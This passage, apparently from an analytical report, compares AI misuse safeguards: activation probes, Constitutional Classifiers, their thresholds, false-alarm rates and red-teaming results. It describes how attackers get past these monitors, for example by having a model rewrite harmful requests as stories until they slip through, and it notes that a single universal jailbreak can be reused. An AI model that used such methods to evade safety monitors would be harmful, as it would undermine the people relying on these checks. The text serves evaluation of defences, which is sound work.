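The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. By design, a computer security student would be wrongly flagged much more often than the average user.

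Kramár and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to a language model. The probe accepts prompts that score below a low threshold and flags those that score above a high one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combined system had a lower weighted error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

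*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe reads activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages, set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and then kept the threshold fixed.

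| Source of test data | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | – | 0.6% |
| The company's automated red-teaming campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Isolated security requests | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Conversations from the vendor Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Conversations from the vendor Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |

The false-alarm rate on Gray Swan's conversations is uncertain, with a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. Even if that rate is excluded, the others differ by a factor of 17 at the same threshold. An operator who can tell coding sessions from security work could set a separate threshold for each.

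Separate thresholds would not have fixed a probe trained on the wrong data. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on their red-teaming campaign alone and another on a similar number of passages from all the sources. They compared the two using AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%, reported on the usual scale. On new campaign conversations, the campaign-only probe scored 0.937, only 0.007 higher than the mixed-data probe. On deployment and vendor conversations, the campaign-only probe scored 0.698 and the mixed-data probe scored 0.836.

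Refitting therefore needs data from the deployment itself, even when a developer can generate huge amounts elsewhere. It is also unknown whether the probe would transfer to another deployed system. The same automated judging process labelled both the training and test conversations, so any errors the process consistently makes would not show up in the error rates.

### New attacks on retrained probes

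Results under attack varied much more than these numbers reflect. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 2.4% of existing jailbreaks but 42.5% of attacks from what they call adaptive red-teaming. In those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and an automated judge kept the rewrites that still produced harmful replies.

The final test set used only one rewriting per request, despite its name. Kramár and colleagues had also tried an attacker that revised its prompts after feedback, but it did not do significantly better. A probe that fails against a single rewriting would presumably do no better against an attacker who keeps revising. Another probe variant missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

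Alfano and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a weaker test. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had made 15,507 attempts against Beam and succeeded in 1,282, or 8.27%. When the researchers replayed the successful attempts, the probe flagged all but 87 before the reply ended, which would have cut the success rate to 0.56%. Shade had adapted to Beam but received no feedback from the probe, so the probe faced a static attack set. The attacks covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and the probe missed at least one successful attempt in 16 of them, so an attacker who found one of those gaps could keep using it.

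### Two versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a filter that a company has rebuilt after attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that language models write from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The paper covers two systems, and their results are easy to confuse.

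Human attackers tested only a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for each successful report. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours of testing, no report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be deployed.

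A later system, which guarded only against chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 more refusals. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The 2025 results include no large human test of a system with a tolerable refusal rate.

The final system in Cunningham and colleagues (2026) runs an activation probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, then combines the two scores. They tested it for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. They also had people attack it and three alternatives. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

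| System tested in 2026 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, with separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier followed by a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
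| Final system, with an activation probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier design's 0.38%, a nearly eightfold difference, but the comparison is unfair to the earlier design. The 0.38% is the increase over an unguarded model in the share of conversations refused, while the 0.05% is a share of all queries, and the two systems covered different topics. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design themselves, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The final system also had a higher refusal rate than two of the alternatives, and its main advantage over them was lower cost.

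The red-teaming rates need similar care because they count vulnerabilities discovered, not successful attacks. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, every later attempt with it may work, so one vulnerability per 198,000 attempts does not mean that an attacker has a one in 198,000 chance of success. The difference between systems is also uncertain. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which makes it look more precise than it is. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger classifier, using automated tools and considerable effort.

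Still, human attackers spent 1,736 hours on a system that refused one query in 2,000 and found no universal jailbreak. This is far better evidence of a usable defence than a low success rate for old jailbreaks. It does not show that adjusting the threshold alone would work, because Anthropic changed the training data, the underlying models and what the classifiers read. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two designs in the table to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, so any difference in robustness between them came from their scores, not from letting one refuse more queries.

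The same two designs provide rare evidence of how a threshold carries over to live traffic. A target rate of 0.1% on WildChat became 0.073% for one and 0.038% for the other. The change was smaller than many frozen thresholds showed on unfamiliar datasets, and the lower rates meant fewer users were affected. It is unknown whether more attacks also got through.

### What outsiders cannot check

A company can measure its refusal rate on live traffic far more precisely than any outsider, but the rate does not separate correct refusals from wrongful ones. At a rate of 0.05%, a service refuses 500 of every million queries. Those 500 might all be attacks, or nearly all questions from chemistry students, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report the split. The figure also excludes successful attacks that nobody noticed. Because it is a one-month average, it does not show whether the rate drifted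 or how often engineers reset a threshold.

Outsiders can send test prompts and count refusals, as Jordan did with six commercial models, but they cannot sample a company's traffic, see its scores and thresholds, or learn which attacks prompted the last refit. Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this, since a published threshold helps attackers, but it means that the most favourable results come from the people who built the systems.

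Anthropic's latest statements don't fill the gap. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers adopt and how they test them. On the day the essay appeared, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

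*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company separately moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, and that no specific incident prompted the move. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. Neither decision measures how well the present classifiers work, since a company might pause because its filters failed against a stronger model or because it had not finished testing them.

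*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei acknowledges that, in Anthropic's safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. To judge whether refitting works, the evaluators would need the date of every refit, the threshold before and after it, and error rates on attacks discovered later. They would also need permission to publish results from months when the system performed poorly.
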